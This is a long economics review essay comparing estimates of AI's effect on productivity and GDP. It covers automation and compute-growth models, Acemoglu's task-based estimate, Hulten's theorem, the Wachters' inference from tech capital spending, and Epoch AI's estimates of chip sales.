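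Growth can still be fast even if the list of tasks is endless. While automation is the limiting factor, the growth rate in the model equals the rate of automation divided by 1 − σ. If machines took over 5% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, growth would be 10%. Faster automation could raise growth to as much as 18%, where capital accumulation becomes the limit.

The 18% growth rate requires households to save a very high share of output, 56%, because in their calibration a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and loses 10% of its value to depreciation. Households choose to save this much because capital earns a net return of 40% a year. If they saved 20%, investment would only just cover depreciation, and the fully automated economy would eventually stop growing. Erdil and Besiroglu get faster growth from much less saving because their AI workers are much cheaper.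 It is therefore hard to predict growth under full automation without knowing what the machines cost.

### Output that grows with computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, leaves saving and prices aside and asks where an economy ends up under two assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power. The second is that the economy's total computing power, Q, grows without limit.

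He separates bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without limiting growth. Producing energy and advancing science are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and literature may be supplementary.

Suppose people alone did some bottleneck task. As computing power grew, everything else would expand, and an extra hour of that task would become more and more valuable. At some point it would pay to divert computing power to the task, even if a computer needed vast resources to do it as well as a person. AI therefore ends up doing all bottleneck work, though people may still do some alongside it. Output becomes

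Y = A × (Q + H) + N

H is the computing power needed to replace the people whose work AI also does. N is what people contribute through supplementary work that isn't worth automating. Both stay fixed while Q grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The effect can be small for years and then grow quickly. Suppose Q is 1% of H, N is zero, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Output rises only 1.5% in the first year, but computing power matches the whole human contribution after about five years and far exceeds it soon afterwards. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth similarly jumps from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%.

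For physical work, Restrepo reinterprets Q in this equation as a bundle of computing power and energy, with computers controlling the machines. If energy and machines grow more slowly than chips, the bundle and output do too. Using the growth rate of chip sales directly in the equation would therefore be a mistake.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, their reply in the same conference volume, that Restrepo assumes the growth of computing power instead of explaining it. In the past, much of that growth came from cheaper chips. But the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have improved much faster, by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI, although Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits.

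If chips and algorithms stopped improving, more computing power would require proportionally more money. Automating many tasks might then never be profitable, and the stock of computing power could settle at a finite level. They also point out that Restrepo's result depends on output doubling when computing power and labour both double, which won't happen if scarce materials such as rare earths limit production.

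However, they think Restrepo assumes more than he needs to about which tasks AI can do. Output can grow without limit even if AI can't do all human work, as long as it can do some set of tasks that is enough, by itself, to keep output growing.

### When growth accelerates

None of the results so far involves growth that keeps accelerating on its own. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, growth accelerates only if technology improves or AI workers get cheaper. They cite a trend of computing hardware halving in price every 2.5 years. Each halving raises the growth rate before depreciation by 62%, for example from 30% to 49%.

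A price trend that comes from outside the economy raises growth only as fast as prices fall. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) analyse the case in which AI does the research behind the trend. Automated research improves chips and software, the additional output funds more research, and growth explodes if these two feedback loops outweigh diminishing returns.

A model in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix shows how such a condition works. It has two key numbers:

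- d is the returns to scale of the inputs that savings can buy. If all of them double while technology stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^d.
- r is the returns to research. If research spending doubles, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^r.

When purchased inputs and research spending both double, output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(d + r). If d + r is above 1, output more than doubles, so the economy can afford the next doubling sooner than the last. The intervals keep shrinking until, mathematically, output becomes infinite at a finite date, though some physical limit would stop growth before then. If d + r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

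Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r in the US economy, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Today savings can buy capital but not workers, so d is about 0.3 and the sum of r and d is far below 1. If savings could also buy workers, d would be about 1 and the sum about 1.32, so growth would explode even though ideas get harder to find.

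Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, and find that growth eventually stops even if automation continues. They hold technology constant, so r is 0 and d is 0.9. With r at 0.32, r + d would be 1.22 and growth would explode. The fixed input would have to earn more than 32% of income to prevent this.

Korinek and Suh also show that an explosion doesn't require full automation. When tasks are neither complements nor substitutes (σ = 1), their equations imply the condition

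Φ + r × Γ > 1

Φ is the automated share of production tasks and Γ is the automated share of research tasks. If the two shares are equal and r is 0.32, growth explodes once machines do about 76% of tasks. If tasks are complements, the threshold would be higher, because the remaining human work would hold back both production and research. Aghion and colleagues likewise argue that a few essential research steps that only people can do may be enough to prevent an explosion.

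The value of r is a weak point in the argument because it describes how past human research raised productivity across the US economy, and automated research on chips or software could have quite different returns. The condition also assumes that better technology multiplies the output of everything else. In the least favourable case that Erdil and Besiroglu consider, technology and the other inputs have to grow in fixed proportion, and 0.32 is too low for an explosion, which would need r to be above 0.5.

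Restrepo also lets AI do research but finds no explosion. In his model, output ends up growing 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With 1/β at 0.32, computing power growing 50% a year would make output grow at a steady rate of about 66% a year. Growth doesn't explode because he takes the growth of computing power as given. If a fixed share of output were spent on computing power at a constant price, better technology would raise output, higher output would let computing power grow faster, and growth in his model would explode too. Whether this could happen depends on how fast factories can turn more money into more chips.

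### From investment to automation and back

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines most of these mechanisms in one simulation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI workers can do every job from the start. In *GATE*, the economy also has to pay to make them capable, through the following steps:

1. Investment goes into chips, chip factories and data centres, and into research on hardware and software. Together these determine the stock of effective compute. Expanding any kind of capital quickly carries extra costs.
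2. Part of the effective compute trains AI systems and part runs them. More training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more computing power for running them increases the number of "digital workers" on each automated task.
3. Human and AI work combine with ordinary capital and, if the user wishes, with an input that can't grow, such as land. The resulting output goes to consumption or back into the first step.

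A dollar of AI investment can go to training, which lets AI automate more tasks, or to running more copies of existing systems, which increases the work done on tasks AI already does. If the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, running more copies adds little and training is the better use. Users can change how strongly tasks complement one another, how much computation full automation requires, and whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force.

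A planner chooses investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner foresees the whole path, but real investors don't know whether the next tenfold increase in computing power will automate much. One extension adds this uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to lower investment and slow automation. Another extension makes the planner undervalue research, as private firms may do when others benefit from their discoveries.

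*GATE* omits technological progress unrelated to AI, which would tend to make its growth rates too low, and shortages of training data, which would tend to make them too high. It also doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks in how hard they are to automate, so it can represent bottlenecks in general but not Kording and Marinescu's claim that physical work will lag behind.

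## The view that the effect on output is small

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, bases his estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) on how many of the tasks people do now AI will make cheaper within ten years, and by how much. The first version of the paper, from April 2024, put the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.71%, or about 0.07% a year (Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024).

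### Multiplying four numbers

The estimate is the product of four numbers.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Ratings of what language models could do |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs per task | 27% | Average of two experiments, on writing and customer support |
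| Labour's share of the cost of a task | 57% | Industry data |

The first two numbers imply that AI will change about 4.6% of all tasks, weighted by their value. The last two imply that these tasks will become about 15% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7%.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no objective measure of success to learn from. When he allows for these harder tasks, his estimate falls to 0.55%.

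GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worth investing in more capital. If capital grew in proportion to output, the GDP gain would be 0.7% divided by labour's share of income, or about 1.2%.

The size of the AI capital stock doesn't appear in this calculation. Ten times as many chips would change the result only if they made more tasks profitable to automate or increased the saving on each.

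### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a theorem that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity improvement in one activity raises total output by the size of the improvement times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. The theorem justifies multiplying a cost share by a saving to estimate the effect on a whole economy, even though industries buy from one another.

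Suppose bookkeeping costs $5 of every $100 of GDP, and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The same bookkeeping now costs $4, and the people and equipment that the other $1 paid for can do other work. In competitive markets, they produce about as much value elsewhere as they did in bookkeeping, so output rises by about $1, or 1%. Firms will also buy more bookkeeping at the lower price, but they value the extra work at only slightly more than it costs, so this adds little to output as long as the saving is small.

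Hulten's theorem can be badly wrong for large changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that an equal fall in productivity would do equal damage. But a large fall in electricity production would be much worse, because so little can replace electricity. Estimating the effect of a large change therefore requires knowing, in addition to sales shares, how easily buyers can substitute one thing for another and how industries depend on each other.

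Like any estimate that holds an income share fixed, the theorem's estimate of the gain from a large improvement is too high if tasks are complements and too low if they are substitutes.

The theorem also assumes that markets already put people and equipment where they are most valuable, and it covers only tasks that already exist, so Acemoglu's formula leaves out gains from new ones. He accepts that new tasks could matter a lot. He told Fortune (2026) that large productivity gains from automation are possible but harder to get than people often think, and that the more promising route is AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before.

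### The record of information technology

The main historical argument for a small effect is the record of computing, which Kording and Marinescu also cite as evidence for saturation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, which is growth of about 45% a year over fifty years. During that time, US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since the late nineteenth century, and information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth. Conversable Economist (2026) asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted such ordinary growth.

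Jones's chart shows the information technology sector earning roughly 3–4.5% of US GDP from 1985 to 2025. The quantity of computing grew enormously, but its price fell nearly as fast, so its share of income changed little by comparison. In the CES function, a constant share implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) close to 1, which would allow more output growth than Kording and Marinescu's 0.6. But the sector's income includes its workers' pay, and people kept finding new uses for computers. Both would hold the share up even if computers and other inputs were complements.

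According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, productivity growth was disappointing for years after personal computers became common and picked up only when firms reorganised around them. Much of the American revival in productivity growth in the 1990s came from retail rather than Silicon Valley.

Steady growth doesn't prove that computers did little, though. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them, in which case AI could be the next technology that keeps it at 2%.

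Jones attributes the modest record to "weak links", the essential, slowly improving tasks that also limit growth in Aghion and colleagues' model. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calculates that an infinite amount of software would make the United States only 2% richer, because software is 2% of GDP.

The same reasoning gives a much larger number for AI. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider infinite productivity in half of all paid work, which is about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.5, GDP rises by 50%. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes this result as evidence of how strongly weak links limit growth. However, a 50% gain spread over twenty years would add two percentage points a year and roughly double US growth. The 50% figure also applies when the inputs to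 all other tasks stay the same. If the people and machines freed by automation moved to those tasks, the formula from the previous section would give 125%.

Weak links could also be temporary. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, automation continues at its historical pace until it reaches every task, and income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to notes on a talk at Princeton (2026).

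### A small input that grows very fast

Growth accounting, unlike Acemoglu's formula, includes the growth of the AI capital stock. Suppose AI capital earns 1% of all income and its quantity grows 2.5-fold in a year, about the recent pace for newly sold computing power. If the share stays at 1%, output is multiplied by 2.5^0.01, an increase of 0.9%. Multiplying the 1% share by the 150% growth gives 1.5% instead, which is correct only if AI capital and the other inputs are perfect substitutes.

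The outcome after that depends on the share. The next table shows the results from the CES function when all other inputs stay fixed and AI capital keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

| | Share falls (σ = 0.5) | Share constant (σ = 1) | Share rises (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth in year 1 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Output growth in year 5 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Share of income after 5 years | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
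| Total gain after 5 years | 1.0% | 4.7% | 19% |
| Total gain after 10 years | 1.0% | 9.6% | 287% |

The three cases look much the same in the first year, so they would be hard to distinguish using a year or two of GDP data. The income share is a better early sign of which case holds. AI capital never adds more than about 1% to output in the first column, which is close to Acemoglu's result, but in the second column it adds more than that every two years.

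The 1% share is realistic. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate the rental value of the AI computing used in the United States at $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, or 0.3% and 0.7% of GDP. The share more than doubled in a year when computing power tripled.

That is weak evidence for the right-hand column, even though it fits, because a share can also rise when a technology is new and still spreading, or when firms buy ahead of demand. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half of the computing goes to training and research, which produces nothing for customers yet. They also hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, which overstates the growth in spending if older chips became cheaper to rent.

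The result also depends on how one measures quantity. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI production, adjusted for the quality of what the models produce, grew about 24-fold in each of 2024 and 2025. At a constant 1% share, that would add 3.2% to output each year instead of 0.9%. But their adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain.

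### Newer numbers in the same formula

The most common criticism of Acemoglu's estimate is that its inputs are out of date. The two experiments behind the 27% saving used models older than GPT-4, and the estimate keeps the set of exposed tasks fixed for ten years while the models improve.

Larger savings per task can't change the result much by themselves. If AI did the 4.6% of tasks with no labour cost, the formula would give only 4.6% × 57% = 2.6%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps the formula but updates the saving using experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It finds gains about three times as large as earlier estimates assumed. Allowing for further progress in the models, it uses an average productivity gain of 175% for the decade.

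Replacing 27% with 175% in the formula, with the other three numbers unchanged, gives 4.6%. But a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time per task, and using 64% instead gives 1.7%. The productivity gain and the time saving are nearly equal when the gain is small, but here the choice between them changes the result almost threefold, which suggests that the gain is too large for Hulten's theorem.

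Changing the number of tasks can alter the estimate more. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and estimates that 42% of current jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their activities. Apollo's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the resulting gain as 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, which is larger than Acemoglu's estimate but still small. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used partly the same method and estimated 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points a year, according to a list compiled by Cunningham (2025). This is at least nine times Acemoglu's yearly figure. Their paper came out only two months after his, so newer AI models can't explain the gap.

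*奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025) summarises work by OECD economists, who expect AI to add about 3 percentage points to productivity over ten years in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, but only 0.1 points in farming, fishing and mining. If consumers don't substitute much between sectors, the economy shifts towards those where productivity grows slowly, as Baumol observed, and the total gain is smaller than the industry figures imply.

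The most recent update is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It starts from data on AI use up to mid-2026 and follows three scenarios to 2030. The table converts gains per task into cost savings and compares the paper's inputs with Acemoglu's. The TFP column uses the simple formula, while the GDP figures for 2030 come from the full model, in which AI also attracts more capital.

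| | Tasks AI could affect | Part of them done with AI | Saving per AI task | TFP gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate, ten years | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Mid-2026 starting point | 14% | 10% | 26–36% | 0.3–0.4% | – |
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 14% | 32% |

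The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's productivity gain several years early. The extreme scenario's gain is twenty times as large, although none of its three inputs is more than about three times its value in the modest scenario. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and the paper gives no probabilities for them. The paper uses exact solutions because the simple formula becomes inaccurate when gains are large. The error is still small in the substantial scenario, where the exact TFP gain is 2.9% and the simple formula gives 3.2%.

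Korinek and McKelvey make a more basic objection to the comparison with computers. Better chips and free online services were useful mainly through the people who used them, so human time limited their effect on the economy. AI could replace some of that human time, in which case the effect of information technology on output would be a poor guide to the effect of AI.

The mid-2026 starting point implies that AI performs only about 1.4% of all tasks, though Korinek and colleagues call their measure of exposure conservative. That share would have to nearly triple by 2030 to reach the modest scenario and rise almost ninefold to reach the substantial one. Acemoglu has changed his view of the technology more than his view of its adoption. In an October 2026 interview, cited in an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he said agentic AI had arrived faster than he expected but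 firms were still slow to use it in production.

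## The view that investment reveals a larger gain

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, base their estimates on technology firms' spending rather than on tasks. A firm that builds a data centre presumably expects it to pay for itself, so the size of the build-out indicates how much firms think AI's productivity has risen. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five largest spenders must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise about 2.7-fold. They estimate that AI will add 5%, 20% or 58% to GDP by 2030, depending on how many more jumps of that size follow.

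### Why a jump in productivity makes firms build

The model has an AI sector and a sector for the rest of the economy. Each has a Cobb–Douglas production function in which capital earns a third of the income:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Here K is the sector's capital in dollars and z is its productivity, which also includes the contribution of its workers.

Firms add AI capital until the last dollar only just covers its cost. Wachter and Wachter set the required return at 15% a year and depreciation at 25%, so the last dollar has to bring in 40 cents a year:

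(1/3) × (z / K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25

If z rises 2.7-fold while the capital stock K stays the same, the last dollar of capital brings in 77 cents instead of 40, so firms have a reason to build. Each addition lowers the return, which reaches 40 cents again when K has also risen 2.7-fold. The desired stock is therefore proportional to z, and a jump in the desired stock implies the same percentage jump in z. The level of the required return doesn't affect this result as long as it stays constant.

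Output rises 93% while firms still have their old capital stock, and reaches 2.7 times its original level once the stock has adjusted. Only the 93% rise is a gain in TFP, the measure Acemoglu uses, and it applies to one small sector.

### Calculating the 2.7-fold gain

Capex at the five firms was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023. It rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter use $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. Capex from 2024 through 2027 totals $2,452 billion. The starting stock is $620 billion, which is 2022 capex of $155 billion divided by the 25% depreciation rate.

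Let m be the factor by which productivity rose just before 2024. The model assumes that firms close the gap between actual and desired capital in a single year:

- In 2024, depreciation leaves firms with 0.75 × 620, and they build the stock up to m × 620.
- In 2025, 2026 and 2027, they only replace what wears out, which costs 0.25 × m × 620 a year.

Total spending is then

620 × (m − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × m × 620 = 620 × (1.75 × m − 0.75)

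Setting this equal to 2,452 gives

m = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The next table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The 15% depreciation rate and the later timing are the authors' alternatives, and the other two rows apply their formula to different spending totals.

| Assumption | Implied rise in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7-fold |
| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 level | 2.4-fold |
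| Spending includes xAI and smaller data-centre firms | 2.9-fold |
| Depreciation is 15% instead of 25% | 2.2-fold |
| Firms close the gap late in the period | 3.4- to 5.0-fold |

The timing of spending matters most. In the model, firms spend about $1,200 billion in 2024 and $420 billion in each later year, whereas real spending started low and kept rising. The real pattern leaves a larger stock because equipment bought in 2027 has had little time to wear out. With 25% depreciation each year, the stock reaches about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the starting stock.

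The 2027 figure, which makes up 44% of the total, is an estimate. No firm had given a number for that year, so Wachter and Wachter worked from signed contracts, leases and revenue forecasts. The estimate still looked reasonable in October 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four largest spenders planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, more than the $690 billion Wachter and Wachter assume. He expects the four to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, close to Wachter and Wachter's $985 billion.

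Because the model measures the stock in dollars, productivity, z, rises when a dollar buys more computing power, even if the AI that runs on it is no better. If chips keep improving at Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year, a dollar will buy about 16 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2023. A stock that nearly tripled in dollars over that time could therefore grow more than 40-fold in H100-equivalents.

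### Why GDP rises much less

The AI sector starts at about 3.1% of output in the model. If its output rises 2.7-fold, the increase is 169% of 3.1%, or about 5% of GDP. The sector would then make up 8% of the economy, so another 2.7-fold rise would add about 14% to GDP. A third would start from 19% and add about 32%.

The three scenarios correspond to one, two and three jumps in total. The model allows one further jump in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

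| Scenario | Further jumps | Assigned probability | AI capital after 2030 | AI share of output | Cumulative GDP gain | Yearly spending to maintain the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | $1.8 trillion | 8% | 5% | $0.4 trillion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | $4.7 trillion | 19% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | $12.8 trillion | 39% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

These gains come on top of normal growth. The moderate scenario adds about 0.8 percentage points a year over seven years. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter compared this to the information technology boom of the 1990s.

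Wachter and Wachter describe even their moderate gain as an order of magnitude above task-based estimates, but they are comparing a gain in GDP with Acemoglu's gain in TFP. His estimate implies a GDP gain of 1.2%, and their moderate gain is four to five times as large. GDP also counts output used to replace worn-out equipment. After subtracting the extra replacement spending, the three gains are about 4%, 15% and 46%.

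The starting share of 3.1% also depends on the model's assumptions. If each extra dollar of AI capital brings in 40 cents a year, and capital earns a third of the sector's income, each extra dollar corresponds to $1.20 of output. The 2.7-fold rise adds about $1.05 trillion of capital, and therefore about $1.26 trillion of output, or 5% of GDP. But a third is the conventional value for a whole economy, and equipment could plausibly earn two-thirds of the income in an industry built around data centres. In that case, the same spending would imply a GDP gain of less than 3%.

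Lowering depreciation to 15% leaves the moderate scenario's GDP gain at about 5%, because a larger starting stock offsets the smaller inferred jump. The singularity scenario's gain falls from 58% to about 39%, because it compounds the smaller jump three times.

The model adds the two sectors' outputs, which makes them perfect substitutes, so a growing AI sector never drives down the price of its own output. This assumption matters less for the first jump, because firms should already have allowed for falling prices when they decided how much to spend. It matters a lot for the other two jumps, which Wachter and Wachter assume are the same size as the first. If intelligence and physical output are complements, as Kording and Marinescu think, a second 2.7-fold rise in productivity would bring in much less extra revenue than the first and justify much less building. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge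 this possibility and say their uncertainty about whether further jumps arrive is meant to cover it.

The model also leaves out any effect of AI on productivity in other industries, so the whole gain comes from the AI sector getting bigger. Jessica Wachter agreed on the call that this omission makes the GDP estimates too low.

### The chance of further jumps

Spending data provide no direct evidence about 2029 and 2030, so the 50% chances are an assumption. Jessica Wachter explained that "nobody knows" and that a coin flip is the best way to model this. Two coin flips together imply a 75% chance that AI productivity will jump at least another 2.7-fold within two years, which is not a neutral starting point, even though a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at 50%.

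Weighted by their probabilities, the three scenarios give an expected GDP gain of 26%, more than half of it from the singularity scenario. The interviewer suggested a 30% chance of another boom instead of 50%. With a 30% chance in each year, the expected gain would be 16%, and with 10% it would be 8.5%. Readers can try other values in the authors' published spreadsheet, *AI transition calculator*.

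Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a think tank newsletter, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful benchmark and the other two as tail cases, even though those two have a combined probability of 75% in the model. That seems the better way to use the paper, since observed and planned spending supports the first jump, while the other jumps rest on industry forecasts.

After 2030, the yearly chance of a jump falls to 4%, a figure Wachter and Wachter derive from the stock market. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of share prices. If investors require an 8% return, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. A jump adds 169%, so a 4% yearly chance produces average growth of about 7% a year. The calculation applies a growth rate for the whole market to one sector, and part of the growth in dividends per share comes from companies buying back their own shares. In the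 moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050 across the simulations, but 44% of them have no further jump.

Firms build more even if a jump is only possible. A 50% chance of one in 2029 raises the stock of AI capital that firms want from about $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion before any jump happens. If neither jump arrives, they want only $1.8 trillion, which costs $441 billion a year to maintain, 60% less than the 2027 capex estimate. Investment would then collapse in the moderate scenario, even though AI had become 2.7 times as productive and no firm had made a mistake. So a slump in AI investment around 2030 wouldn't by itself prove that the earlier spending was a bubble.

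### If firms are wrong

The calculation gives the gain that managers expect, which may differ from the true gain. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter call the 2.7-fold gain a lower bound in one place and an upper bound in another. It is a lower bound on the gain firms expect, because the calculation assumes that they only just break even, and an upper bound on the true gain if firms are too optimistic, for instance because larger models stop getting better.

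An audience member on the Capitol Forum call asked whether the paper assumes that the investments are rational. Jessica Wachter agreed that it does. She defended the assumption by arguing that the largest US companies have allocated capital well over the past twenty years or so, and that price-earnings ratios are less extreme than in the dot-com years. The interviewer disagreed, citing Meta's spending on the metaverse.

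The paper's most worrying precedent is the fibre-optic network of the late 1990s, which firms built far ahead of demand. Jessica Wachter pointed out that all those cables carry traffic today. The paper makes a similar argument about American railways, whose network kept growing for decades after the construction boom and shrank only when cars and highways replaced it.

These precedents are less reassuring for chips than for cables or track. At the paper's depreciation rate, AI equipment keeps only 24% of its value after five years, so equipment bought too early will have lost most of its value by the time demand arrives. The buildings last longer. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about 35% of its technical infrastructure spending goes into data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

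Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that a boom based on mistaken prices can still leave the economy permanently richer. In his model, AI capital shifts income towards its owners, who save more of it than workers do. The extra saving lowers interest rates, which makes a large capital stock affordable to maintain. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, but rational investors starting at the low level would never invest enough to reach the high one. Excessive optimism can move the economy to the high level, but it slides back if prices fall before firms have installed enough capital.

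If Caballero is right, spending is a poor measure of the productivity gain, because part of the spending comes from a belief that later proves false. The lasting gain in output would depend on how much firms had built before the correction.

Revenue is a more direct test than spending. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), the investment pays off only if AI revenue covers depreciation, running costs and the required return on the capital. In the moderate scenario, depreciation and the required return alone come to about $700 billion a year, nearly three times the figure for the starting capital stock.

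Demand was strong in October 2026. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year and that Microsoft said demand still exceeded supply. Alphabet's shares nevertheless fell almost 13%, partly because its search business was slowing. Cloud revenue is incomplete evidence because some of the largest customers are AI companies that have yet to show they can pay for what they have ordered. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on commitments from two such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

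### If firms are racing for the same market

Firms can also overbuild without any of them misjudging the technology. In 1980 Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when the winner of a research race takes the whole market, competitors together invest more than is best for them as a group. The five firms are building for many of the same customers, and each may be counting on sales that only one of them can make.

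Wachter and Wachter reply by treating each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. They apply the same formula to its own spending:

| Firm | Capex in 2022 | Capex, 2024–2027 | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0-fold |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6-fold |
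| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1-fold |
| All five | $155 billion | $2,452 billion | 2.7-fold |

They conclude that the implied jump is large even when calculated firm by firm. However, the five results have to average 2.7 when weighted by the firms' starting stocks, because they use the same formula and the same spending. The results show that the jump doesn't come from one unusual firm, but they can't be used to separate a gain in productivity from a hoped-for gain in market share. If five equal firms each expected to take over the entire market, each would want to grow fivefold even if AI had not improved at all. Such hopes could easily explain a planned 2.7-fold expansion.

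Firms may also invest to keep their existing customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes cloud companies' capex as partly defensive, because a firm that stops building could lose business to its rivals. Spending $100 billion can be rational for a firm that would otherwise lose more than that, even if the industry earns nothing extra. Under the formula, this spending would imply higher productivity.

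Wachter and Wachter note that investment could also understate the gain firms expect. Cautious managers may invest too little, and firms with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. In either case, the expected gain would be larger than 2.7-fold. But deliberate restraint is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold rise in capex over five years, and Jessica Wachter described the firms as "viciously competing".

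## How fast the AI capital stock is growing

In Kording and Marinescu's simulations, AI capital doubles either every six months or every 24 months. Over five years, the first pace multiplies the stock about a thousandfold and the second less than sixfold, so it matters a lot which is closer to the actual pace. Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers sales mainly from company accounts.

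### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates its sales in four steps:

1. Take the revenue from AI computing hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this came to $102.3 billion.
2. Split the revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly using what its executives tell investors.
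3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get a number of chips.
4. Convert that number to H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at $43,000 each, or $23.3 billion in total. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents. An H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China, counts as only 0.15 of an H100.

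Prices are the hardest input to estimate, with published figures for a single H100 ranging from $20,000 to $40,000. But Nvidia's sales figures provide a good check on the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The totals are close, but the model has fewer Blackwell chips, which each do much more work, so its total in H100-equivalents is about 7% below Nvidia's.

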